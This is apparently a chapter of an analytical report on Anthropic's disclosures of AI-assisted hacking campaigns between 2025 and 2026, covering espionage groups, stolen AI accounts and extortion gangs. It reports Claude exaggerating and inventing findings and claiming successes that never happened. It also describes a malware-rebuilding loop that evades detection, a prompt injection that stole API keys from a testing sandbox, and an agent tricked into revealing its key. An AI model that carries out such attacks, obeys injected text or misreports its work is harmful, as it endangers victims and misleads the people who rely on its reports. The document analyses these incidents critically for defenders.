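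Graham also gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. That makes the human share one in eleven, or 9 percent, close to the bottom of the stated range. Counting actions gives a much smaller human share. Six human decisions against only 1,000 requests to the model would be 0.6 percent, and Anthropic recorded thousands of requests at the peak.

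The Mexican government breach shows that such a percentage is a poor measure of control. The attacker's prompts made up 17 percent of all recorded prompts and commands, which is within the range Anthropic gives for GTG-1002. But the attacker wrote more than a thousand prompts, which means directing the work closely rather than occasionally approving it.

Anthropic could see only what happened on its own platform, and it inferred the division of labour between Claude and the human operators from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. If an operator checked a stolen password by hand or broke into a system without Claude, Anthropic might have had no record of it. The estimate that humans did 10 to 20 percent of the campaign's work is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

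The largest omission may be the time it took to build the program. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. Nobody has published how long it took, so suppose it took 160 hours. Suppose also that each of the 30 targets needed the longest times in both of Anthropic's examples, a total of 10 hours for Claude and 30 minutes for people. The operation would then have taken 300 hours of Claude's time and 15 hours of human time, a human share of about 5 percent. Adding the 160 hours of building to the human time raises that share to about 37 percent.

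That higher figure would fall with use, because the group had to build the program only once. In this example, the human share would drop to 9 percent after 300 targets. The critics who point to the human preparation are right about this first campaign, but their argument weakens each time the group, or anyone who copies the program, uses it again.

So the 80 to 90 percent figure is best understood as a rough estimate of Claude's share of the hands-on work once the program existed and someone had chosen a target. It does not measure how much the people mattered, because a five-minute decision about which files to steal can determine whether an espionage operation was worthwhile.

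### A correction about speed

Anthropic also cited the speed of the requests as evidence of autonomy. It originally wrote in its summary post that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second", and added a note about the error.

The original figure was roughly a thousand times too high, and Hoodline (2025), a local news site in San Francisco, had already repeated it as a pace that no human team could match. The corrected rate is still faster than a person could type requests into a chat window, so it supports the claim that a program was sending them.

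But the corrected rate is less remarkable than it sounds. Thirty instances of Claude, each making one request every ten seconds, would make three requests per second. Any company that builds a service on a language model can produce such traffic. The rate shows that people were not typing the requests one by one, but a simple script could have sent them in a fixed order, so the rate does not show that Claude was deciding what to do next.

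Anthropic corrected the error quickly and openly, but the error still gave critics a reason to distrust the rest of the account. It was in one of the few numbers in the post that readers could have recognised as implausible. They have no similar way to notice a mistake in the number of intrusions or the share of the work done by the AI.

### False findings

Claude exaggerated and invented findings, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It claimed to have obtained logins, but they did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. According to Graham, it also reported successes that had not happened. The operators had to spend time checking its results.

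A program can catch a false password by trying it, but catching a mistake about whether a document is secret and valuable may take someone who knows the subject. Claude's errors would therefore have caused the attackers the most trouble when it sorted stolen data, the task Anthropic says it did with the least human direction.

The report states that the operators had to validate all of Claude's claims carefully, but this does not fit its examples well, because nobody can carefully check four hours of work on a network in ten minutes. Either the operators accepted many of Claude's claims without careful checking, or the examples understate how much checking they did. Anthropic gives no error rate that would help decide between these explanations.

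AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) mentioned the false findings but also described the case as the first in which a model was "left to carry out operations independently". "Independently" is too strong, because people approved the work at several stages and checked the results.

### What the critics doubted

Critics most often complained that Anthropic had published nothing other researchers could check. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this, but Anthropic published none and did not name the tools. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained no "actionable intelligence". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, which included technical details of a group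 believed to have links to China.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Graham told Congress that other AI developers had received them too. Private sharing would help the recipients find the same attackers, but it does not let the public judge whether the campaign happened as described. In the coverage, no recipient confirms what it received.

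AI use is also hard to document from outside. Volexity had to infer it from signs such as nonsensical decisions and a fast pace, and said no single piece of evidence could prove it. Anthropic had direct records of what the attackers asked Claude to do, but could see much less of what happened in the victims' networks. A convincing account of the GTG-1002 campaign would need both Anthropic's records and evidence from the victims, who have not supplied theirs.

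Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the case but regretted the lack of detail. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, she wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, which the attackers could have done with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene. Answering these questions would be more useful than settling whether the correct figure is 80 or 90 percent, because the answers would show defenders where the attackers had gained the most from AI.

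In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, academics disagreed about how new the operation was. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure and thought existing scripts could achieve similar savings. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial. He thought the important change was that the AI largely directed the sequence of steps.

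Whether Wilkes or Mitrokotsa is right depends on what Claude did between steps. A conventional script follows rules written in advance, and stops or fails when it meets something unexpected. A language model can read an unfamiliar error message or a database with strange labels and choose a sensible next action. If GTG-1002 used Claude this way throughout, Wilkes is right that the operation was new in kind. If the surrounding program made most of the choices, Mitrokotsa's description of advanced automation is closer. Anthropic's examples, in which Claude writes code for a specific weakness and works out what a stolen database contains, support Wilkes's view for at least part of the operation.

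Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have something to gain. Its report recommends that defenders use AI, which Anthropic sells, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for chip controls. But LeCun was not neutral either, since he worked for a competitor that published open models. Publishing the report also meant telling Anthropic's customers that its safeguards had failed against spies for up to two weeks.

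A better argument against calling the campaign a breakthrough is that most of the roughly 30 targets kept the attackers out. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get more from the models than everyone else does. Murray accepted part of this criticism, but wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that even someone who finds current AI hacking "lame" would be foolish to expect it to stay that way.

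Later cases provide the best support for Anthropic's general account. In November 2025, many of the security researchers whom journalists interviewed thought AI agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input. Within three months, an attacker had used Claude to run thousands of commands in Mexican government networks, and outside researchers had recovered the conversations. The Mexican case does not confirm what happened in GTG-1002, but it makes Anthropic's account of what Claude could do much easier to believe.

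### Claude as an operator

In GTG-1002, Claude worked for hours between human decisions. The adviser assumption, that the model gives advice while a person carries out the attack, therefore fails more clearly than in GTG-2002, where the attacker was present throughout. Even Mitrokotsa, who rejected the claim of high autonomy, accepted that the AI had mapped networks and collected logins while people supervised.

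Supervision is still a form of control, and the approvals had two purposes. People checked Claude's findings because Claude made mistakes, and a more reliable model would need less checking. But a spy agency might want a person to approve stealing data from a foreign government even if its software never made mistakes, because discovery could have diplomatic consequences. The approval step therefore doesn't prove that the model couldn't have continued without it. Graham told Congress that the attack "fundamentally required" a human operator, but neither he nor the report describes an attempt to run it without approvals.

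The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), which announced the December hearing, called the operation "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous". "Partially autonomous" is fair, but "AI-assisted" understates Claude's role, because the term could equally describe the state groups of early 2024, which had used models to translate texts and debug code.

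GTG-1002 came close to the High level in OpenAI's 2023 framework but did not reach it, because people still had to approve each new stage. Whether it met the 2025 definition depends partly on how well defended the targets were. Anthropic did not describe the defences of the systems the group entered. Some victims were large technology companies and government agencies, which often have good defences, but a large organisation can still have a neglected server. The campaign is suggestive evidence, but not proof, that Claude, with the right program around it, was near OpenAI's High level.

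### An attack without a technical breakthrough

Of the campaigns up to that point, GTG-1002 is the best test of the hardest-step assumption, which holds that the danger lies in a model's ability to do the most difficult technical work. A well-resourced state group is the kind of attacker that would want previously unknown flaws and original malware. Yet this group relied overwhelmingly on free tools, and Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic later gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although the group had used only about as many techniques as medium-risk actors.

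Some of Claude's work required skill. It found weaknesses in the targets' systems and wrote code to exploit at least one of them. A weakness in a company's own website may be unknown until an attacker finds it, even when it belongs to a familiar type, so the operation did involve discovering flaws. But professional testers routinely find familiar types of mistakes in a single organisation's website. The frameworks mainly covered much rarer abilities, such as finding new flaws in widely used and well-protected software.

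The campaign contradicts the assumption that weaker models are safe, since the group got into technology companies and government agencies with a model that relied on known methods. The group failed to breach most of its targets, perhaps because Claude could not do the hardest step. If so, a model that could do that step would have been far more dangerous.

A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort. In a hypothetical example, a skilled team without AI has time to attack five targets and breaks into 40 percent of them, or two. A group that uses a model to attack 30 targets and breaks into 13 percent of them gets into about four. The second group has about twice as many victims, although its success rate, the usual measure of hacking skill, is much lower.

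The result is less certain for espionage than for extortion, because spies care more about who the victim is. An extortionist can switch from a well-defended hospital to a poorly defended one, but a spy who wants one company's designs cannot get them from another company. Making many attempts helps a spy agency most when it has a long list of acceptable targets, as GTG-1002 apparently did.

The case gives much less support to the idea that AI has made such operations possible for beginners. Anthropic's report concludes that less experienced groups can "now potentially" carry out large attacks like this one. Klein went further in VentureBeat, claiming that work that used to need specialised skills now needs only basic knowledge of prompting. But he had told CyberScoop that building the program was the hardest part, and Graham told Congress that the group was sophisticated and well resourced.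 The skilled work had moved from carrying out the attack to designing the program beforehand, so a beginner could benefit only by obtaining a program that somebody else had built.

### Predicted, but not so soon

Anthropic wrote that it had predicted these capabilities would continue to evolve, and that the speed with which they had done so "at scale" stood out. All three developers had described models that run attacks in their published threat models, but as a future danger. GTG-1002 is therefore a mismatch of timing, and a clearer one than GTG-2002, because the model's role in the attack was closer to what the developers had described.

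Anthropic's admission that it was surprised is credible because the company had nothing to gain by making it. But Anthropic made it after the event, and the report doesn't cite an earlier, dated forecast, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic had expected an operation like this in 2026 or in 2030.

Klein describes how misuse changed over about six months. In March 2025, attackers were still copying text out of chatbot conversations to build malware and phishing messages. After Claude Code became available, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, one group had a system that could attack several organisations at once.

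Better models explain only part of that change. Anthropic's tests showed its models' cyber capabilities doubling every six months. At that rate, they would have grown by about 40 percent between June, when Anthropic identified GTG-2002, and September. That increase does not easily explain the shift from an attacker who directed the work throughout to operators who made a few decisions per target. The calculation is only a rough guide, because capability scores don't measure autonomy, but it fits Klein's view that the program around the model accounted for much of the change.

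*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, states that GTG-1002 "marked a qualitative change". That reasonably describes what the attackers did with Claude, but not Claude itself, which Anthropic's customers had been using for months on long programming tasks.

This makes the timing hard to predict by testing a model before its release. OpenAI already tested its models with the best supporting software it had, and such tests may give a developer a good idea of what a skilled group could build. But attackers can improve their software after the tests end. The same model that needed constant direction in June could work for hours on its own in September if someone had written better software around it.

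## Espionage with continuously running agents, 2026

The operators of GTG-1002 worked office hours and approved each new stage of an attack, but on 10 September 2026 Anthropic described two espionage groups whose AI agents did some of the work unattended. GTG-20006, which includes at least one Russian speaker, used agents to rebuild its malware when security software began to recognise it. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, used agents to look for unknown software flaws, scan for targets and collect documents while its members were away.

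### What GTG-20006 stole

Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations as targets of GTG-20006, including those it had only planned to attack or had examined from outside. The targets included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop wrote in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which again confuses targets with victims.

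The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied the parts. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

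Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) described only the group's methods as consistent with Midnight Blizzard's.

### The malware-rebuilding loop

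When defenders learn to recognise spies' malware, the spies usually have to spend time and money replacing it. GTG-20006 automated this work. Its agents checked whether security products were detecting the malware in use. If one was, the agents changed the program, rebuilt it and tested it again, repeating this until none of the products they checked detected it. The human operators stepped in mainly to improve the agents' standing instructions.

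As a hypothetical example, suppose defenders detect each version of the malware after D days, and the attacker then needs R days to replace it. The attacker has an undetected version for D / (D + R) of the time.

| Invented figures | Slow detection | Fast detection |
|---|---|---|
| Days until detection | 20 | 2 |
| Time with an undetected version, if rebuilding takes 10 days | 67% | 17% |
| Time with an undetected version, if rebuilding takes 0.1 days | 99.5% | 95% |
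| Detections per year, if rebuilding takes 10 days | 12 | 30 |
| Detections per year, if rebuilding takes 0.1 days | 18 | 174 |

Faster rebuilding hurts the fast defenders most. Against them, the attacker used to have a working tool only about 17 percent of the time. Once rebuilding is quick, these defenders have to produce nearly six times as many detections, and the attacker still has a working tool 95 percent of the time. To get back to 17 percent, they would have to detect each new version within about half an hour.

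The example assumes that every rebuild succeeds and that each new version lasts as long as the one before. Anthropic has not published how many times the agents rebuilt anything, how long it took or how often they failed, so readers can't check these assumptions. Anthropic itself says that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders can deploy them.

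Anthropic is also unclear about how independently the loop ran. It writes in one passage that the agents modified the malware autonomously, and in another that the actor "used Claude" to do it. It also cites GTG-20006 as an example of a group in which a person made each targeting decision. These descriptions are compatible if agents maintained the tools while people chose the victims.

Tools for disguising malware automatically already existed, and the ransomware seller GTG-5004 offered one. A language model can also work out which part of the malware a security product has detected and rewrite that part, which is probably harder to anticipate than a standard disguise.

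But the loop only helps against defences that look for the malware. The group mainly got into email accounts by tricking people into approving the attackers' access on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page. Organisations can block that type of sign-in, and a new version of the malware would not get around the block. The loop also can't respond to a detection that the attackers don't notice.

### Microsoft's report on the hotel attacks

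The best outside evidence about GTG-20006 appeared six weeks before Anthropic's report. On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) described attacks, which it called CaptiveCrunch, on guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues. When guests connected, the attackers sent them to fake sign-in pages or to malware disguised as a software update. Microsoft attributed the attacks to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard because of similarities in technique, social engineering and choice of victims.

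Anthropic says that GTG-20006 reached the guests by compromising at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers got in, but it suspected access to a shared service because the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems. That suspicion fits Anthropic's account well, and one of the malware names Anthropic lists, CloudSyncSvc, resembles CloudSync Console, the false brand name Microsoft found on the attackers' control panel.

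The reports differ somewhat on the campaign's dates and purpose. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) dated it to June and placed it in several US cities and parts of India and Saudi Arabia, while Microsoft had seen it since early May. The security company ReliaQuest thought the attackers wanted the accounts of corporate travellers. According to Anthropic, the attackers were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. Both companies could be right, because a compromised hotel network affects every guest and the group used stolen guest records to decide whom to pursue.

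Microsoft gives more limited support to the claims about AI. It observed AI supporting "a significant portion" of the operations and saw the attackers revise one malicious program rapidly. Another program contained comments explaining how it avoided particular Microsoft detections, and Microsoft suspected from their tidy style that AI had helped write the code. Somebody had evidently changed the malware in response to those detections, as the loop would do.

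However, a team of human programmers could have done the same, and Microsoft does not describe agents that rebuilt malware by themselves. It published identifying details for only one sample of each program, too few to show how often new versions appeared. Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for help with the investigation, so some of what it knew about the use of AI may have come from them. Its report is strong evidence that the hotel attacks happened, but it does not confirm that agents rebuilt the malware in a continuous loop.

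### GTG-10007 and its standing agents

GTG-10007 probably worked from Changsha, in Hunan, China. Two of its operators were undergraduates in computing and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The two were only part of the group, whose size Anthropic does not give, although CyberScoop described the search for vulnerabilities as the work of two undergraduates.

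Much of the group's system ran continuously. Thirteen scheduled agents downloaded material such as military doctrine, contract notices and defence news from public websites. Other software summarised and scored the results in the style of an intelligence report. Another set of agents looked for exposed systems, checked them against known flaws and used the results to widen the next search. The system saved target lists, stolen logins and instructions so a new session could start where the last one stopped.

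The agents that ran without supervision mostly did the less harmful work, such as downloading public documents, which damages nobody directly. People took part in the intrusions. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and reports that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it investigated.

The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Yet Anthropic states that the group's hands-on work was "exclusively" against victims in China. The agency's records may have come from an automated attack, but Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy.

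It is also unclear whom the group worked for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the public material the group collected matched the priorities of state intelligence. But Anthropic names no sponsor, and breaking into Chinese companies would be an unusual assignment for a Chinese spy agency. The group may have been contractors, or students building a record that an employer would value.

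### How many of the flaws were real?

The group's agents took apart the software of network devices, suggested where it might be vulnerable, wrote code to attack it and tested that code on the group's own copies. In one month, a single workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" previously unknown flaws. Some of these may not have been real. Claude had exaggerated and invented findings in GTG-1002, and Anthropic does not say how many of the flaws survived testing.

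Anthropic has better evidence of a separate effort against a major security product, the kind organisations install to detect intruders. The group found several previously unknown flaws in the product and validated them in its own laboratory. It also produced working exploits for several families of network and security devices. The attackers themselves ran the practical test that these results passed. Anthropic does not name the products or any manufacturer that has confirmed a flaw.

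The group tried exploits against the same kinds of devices at several government organisations. Anthropic reports no success in those attempts, and says the group got into victims' networks through routes including weak or stolen passwords and exposed consoles. It also says that no operation in its report depended on an entirely new technique. So the public evidence supports the claim that the group discovered flaws, but not that it used them to break into anyone's network.

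Even a high rate of false findings might not have mattered much. If the workflow produced 15 possible flaws in a month and only one in five was real, the group would have gained three real flaws and spent effort testing the other twelve, though the agents did much of that testing.

### How Anthropic had rated the models

Anthropic found only Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in these operations, not its more capable Fable and Mythos models, but does not say which versions each group used. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an online critique of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, pointed out that the company still had no formal cyber threshold, even though the model had scored about 100 percent on one set of hacking tests. Anthropic had said it could no longer track progress with the available tests.

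The closest thing to a threshold was Anthropic's comparison with Mythos, whose first version, Mythos Preview, it had kept from general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, rated the model "substantially behind Mythos Preview on cyber capabilities". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, placed that model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The table gives results from two tests without safeguards. In the first, a model had to find a flaw in widely used open-source software without hints and then try to exploit it. In the second, it had to exploit known flaws in part of the Firefox browser.

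| Result without safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% |
| Open-source targets where it reached the top exploit score | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| Firefox attempts that gave a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 was far behind at exploiting flaws, but it still found a flaw in more than a third of the open-source targets. A group that can search day and night does not need a high success rate, and network devices may be easier to attack than a modern browser. Opus 5 had almost caught up at finding flaws, but it came out so late that it could explain at most the last weeks of activity in Anthropic's report, which ends in August.

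The gap was smaller still in attacks on whole networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that an early version of Opus 5 was about as good as the Mythos models at attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it had access. Judged by its ability to write exploits, Opus 5 would have seemed considerably less dangerous.

Safeguards should have prevented much of GTG-10007's research. In one test, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8 percent of the known flaws without its standard safeguards and only 1 percent with them. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code but blocks it from doing so in compiled programs, because attackers more often need to search compiled programs. GTG-10007's agents worked mainly on compiled programs and made thousands of requests. The group may have used older models with weaker safeguards or found a way past the newer safeguards,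 but Anthropic has not explained which.

### Risks that developers had named

The published threat models included both espionage and flaw discovery. Anthropic's May 2025 policy mentioned hard-to-detect intrusions, and GTG-10007's research closely matches the part of OpenAI's High level on finding and exploiting flaws. Developers wrongly expected that pathway to come from stronger models or more expert attackers.

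The case is better evidence of what the models can do than of how little skill attackers need. Unlike the other campaigns, it included flaw-hunting, which the hardest-step assumption treats as the start of serious danger, and the group did this with models that Anthropic had ranked below its best. But the students had security training and were not beginners, and they or their colleagues also had to design the workflows, set up a laboratory and recognise a useful result. Continuous flaw-hunting no longer seems to need a large team of experts, but there is no sign that it can be done without expertise.

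The rebuilding loop fits the published threat models less well. Microsoft had already seen state groups use AI to help them avoid detection in early 2024, but none of the frameworks covered how quickly an attacker could recover after being detected. The loop also weakens Anthropic's suggestion that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities. Defenders would still have to get each update to many organisations without blocking legitimate programs, while an attacker needs only one new version that works.

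## Thefts and attacks run on stolen AI accounts, 2026

When Anthropic found GTG-10007, it banned the group's accounts. A ban is less useful in four other cases from the same September 2026 report, because the access to Claude was stolen from honest customers. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters (GTG-50014), a Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) and a French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) used stolen access to run attacks. GTG-50021 stole access in order to sell it.

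Programs that use a model over the internet identify themselves with an API key, a secret code that the provider uses to bill the key's owner. People who log in through a website or a coding agent get a session token instead, which shows that they have already logged in. Anyone who copies a key or token can use the model through the owner's account without a password.

### What a thief gains

Anthropic sums up the gains from stolen AI accounts as loot, compute and cover. The loot is their resale value. Brokers supply stolen keys and tokens to unauthorised resellers, who offer cheap access to models and switch to new keys as the old ones run out. Attackers can also buy keys from these brokers instead of stealing them.

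When attackers use a stolen AI account for its compute, the owner pays. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that over two days in February, somebody with a stolen key for Google's Gemini models ran up a bill of about $82,000 for a three-developer firm in Mexico that normally paid $180 a month. The firm said Google had not offered to reduce the bill. Jagran's *अब डेटा नहीं, AI की चाबी चुरा रहे साइबर अपराधी* cites a CrowdStrike case in which attackers using a company's AI access sent about 200,000 requests in the first two minutes, or nearly 1,700 a second.

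In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, was running agents on a personal server. A fault in an AI-written app had silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, got an agent to reveal its API key and used about $600,000 worth of access to public models over three weeks (METR, 2026). METR lost no money because the models' developer had given it this access for free. METR does not say what the attacker did with the access, but it was worth about $29,000 a day, which few lone criminals could have paid.

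The key also helped hide the attacker, since the requests seemed to come from METR. Staff there were used to very large experiments and to strange error messages that often meant nothing. Not all of them could see on their dashboard the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding its limits, and because METR was not billed, nobody had a budget to monitor. An organisation with small, steady AI use would probably have noticed sooner, but the Mexican firm's case shows that even two days can be expensive.

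Criminals most commonly steal keys that customers have left by mistake in public code, mobile apps, packaged software and chatbots. They search all of these constantly. METR suspects that its attacker searched newly registered websites for AI-written ones that mentioned agents or language models.

The attackers who stole keys gained access to Anthropic's models by breaking into its customers' systems. Anthropic's 2025 policy had covered in detail the danger of attackers getting into its own systems, which the company says none of them did.

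### Discount access to Claude

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but gave customers answers from a different model. The software customers installed to use the service also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic describes a similar operation that would have been harder to stop by closing accounts. The criminals ran websites that posed as a service connecting customers to several models, and persuaded visitors to install fake versions of programs such as Claude Code. The fake program stayed on the victim's computer and sent the criminals each new login, so if a developer reset a stolen session, the criminals would get the replacement when the victim logged in again.

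S-RM's *Claude AI targeted by session hijacking malware* (2026) reported a similar threat on 4 September, six days before Anthropic published its cases, but the similarity does not prove that the same people were involved. Anthropic does not say how many customers or stolen accounts GTG-50021 had, so it is hard to judge how much of the trade in stolen access the group supplied.

### ShinyHunters and its victims' keys

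ShinyHunters, a data extortion group, has survived forum closures, arrests and its founders' convictions, according to Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*. Anthropic suspects that several clusters of Claude users, tracked together as GTG-50014, were affiliates of the group. The clusters had their own tools and working methods, but Anthropic concluded that they belonged to one operation because of their approaches and aims. Many extortionists have similar aims, which is a reason to keep the word "suspected", though some headlines and summaries dropped it.

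One affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations. The affiliate then copied a store of active logins containing more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens across more than 40 corporate customers. Anthropic says this took about 34 hours and that AI agents did nearly all of the work.

It is unclear whether the 34 hours cover the whole theft or only the theft of the tokens. The number of tokens is a poor measure of the work, because a single copied database can contain all of them. Finding the database and working out what the tokens opened was probably harder than copying it. But the tokens were valuable because each could give the affiliate a way into another company. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 40 companies the affiliate then entered.

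Another attacker got into a software provider through a flaw in its web pages and took data from thousands of customer organisations. Claude helped the attacker understand the provider's interfaces and build tools to copy the data in bulk. Other victims included a technology provider, which lost more than a terabyte of data containing millions of payment card records, and an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records.

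Some details are only the attackers' claims. They said they could control the charging current of electric cars at the homes of an energy company's customers. One said that two companies had paid bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for bug reports, although the same person was breaking into and extorting both companies.

Few of the methods were new. Most break-ins began with stolen passwords or keys, and the affiliates also deceived employees by phone and email. A French speaker who went by frkoo used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for secrets their developers had left inside. A second program collected stolen access tokens for GitHub, where programmers store code. These two operations provided the access for most of the confirmed breaches Anthropic associates with frkoo.

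As in the FortiGate campaign, the model probably helped most after the break-ins. Anthropic writes that the operators often did not understand the networks they had entered and left the details to the agent. In one attack, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summed up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which fits ShinyHunters well.

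The FBI has linked ShinyHunters to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in extortion payments, according to *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026). That averages about $500,000 per breach. At that average, an affiliate who succeeds four times a year takes $2 million. If agents tripled the affiliate's attempts, and the success rate and average payment stayed the same, the expected-harm formula would give $6 million a year. However, the FBI's totals cover the whole group and do not separate out the breaches in which AI helped.

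In February 2026, a native Dutch speaker phoned the mobile company Odido and tricked an employee into logging in at a fake website. The group then stole data on more than 6.2 million people, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026).

The affiliates stole AI keys during several intrusions. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe a digital identity company. Affiliates also continued an attack on a nonprofit, and frkoo kept developing a shop for stolen payment cards, whose web address imitated that of the French national police. The owner of the stolen key was paying for these attacks and appeared responsible for them to anyone who looked only at the account.

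### The arrests of September and October 2026

Dutch police arrested a suspected ShinyHunters member on 15 September, five days after Anthropic's report. A Rotterdam court later ordered another 90 days of detention, according to ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026). The statements quoted there do not mention Claude, and there is no public sign that the man was one of the users Anthropic had tracked.

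KrebsOnSecurity reported that the remaining members responded by escalating their attacks. They stole data from the FBI and extorted a rival ransomware group. *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the attackers got into the FBI's recruitment website through a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software and took two to three terabytes of data. On 29 September, Jordanian authorities detained a 17-year-old, who is said to be cooperating with the FBI. On 9 October, the FBI's director announced the arrest of another suspect, whom court documents identify as a Canadian security executive.

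According to Cybernews' *Feds say ransom negotiator actually ran ShinyHunters extortion site* (2026), the ShinyHunters extortion site, which had listed nearly 100 organisations since May, has shut down. Cybernews also reported that the Dutch police had accessed their suspect's private messages and found conversations with ransom negotiators. Finding these leads did not require tracing an AI account.

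Arrests can remove attackers whom a ban would only cut off from one way of using a model. But the group's most damaging attack on a government came after the first arrest, apparently because a teenager had since taken over the group's name. It is too early to tell whether the later arrests will have a lasting effect.

These events confirm that ShinyHunters is a serious criminal group, but not what Claude did for it. News reports, including CyberScoop's and the Reuters story in The Business Times, *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026), relied on Anthropic for that. Anthropic published internet addresses and other indicators this time, which it had not done for GTG-1002, so defenders can at least search their own records for the same attackers. Security experts largely applauded Anthropic's report, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked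 spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

### Thirty AI companies in four days

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion, the actor stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale on criminal forums. The actor then turned to companies that build products and services around AI models.

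One of the targeted companies ran an automated sandbox, a separate environment for evaluations. The actor planted malicious instructions in it. This method, called prompt injection, works because a language model can mistake text it is processing for an order. It gave the actor the login details stored in the sandbox, including the company's API keys for models from several developers. The actor's system then switched from its own keys to the stolen ones and continued to attack both the company and unrelated targets at the company's expense.

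In a later campaign from the same servers, the actor attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. The actor had found a method that worked and repeated it with small changes for each company. Anthropic does not report how many of these attacks succeeded.

The actor said it wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Seeking access through outside companies was still a sensible plan, because some organisations that test models hold keys to unreleased models or to versions without the usual safeguards.

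METR handles such keys and was also attacked in early May 2026. Someone had warned it about hackers who seemed to want money and may have wanted access to frontier models. The attackers used agents heavily to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to deceive staff. The campaign resembles GTG-50020's, but METR's attackers are unidentified, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026).

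METR found no sign that the attackers reached any private data, but this was partly luck. During the campaign, METR had accidentally put some sensitive material in a database that outsiders could query through its website, and a flaw would have let them read it. The attackers briefly tried that entry point but apparently did not notice the flaw. An independent researcher later found the flaw and told METR.

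### One hacktivist and 42 targets

In the spring of 2026, GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist had written a program that searched public software packages for keys and checked which ones worked. The program then spread the requests over several keys, so that they blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

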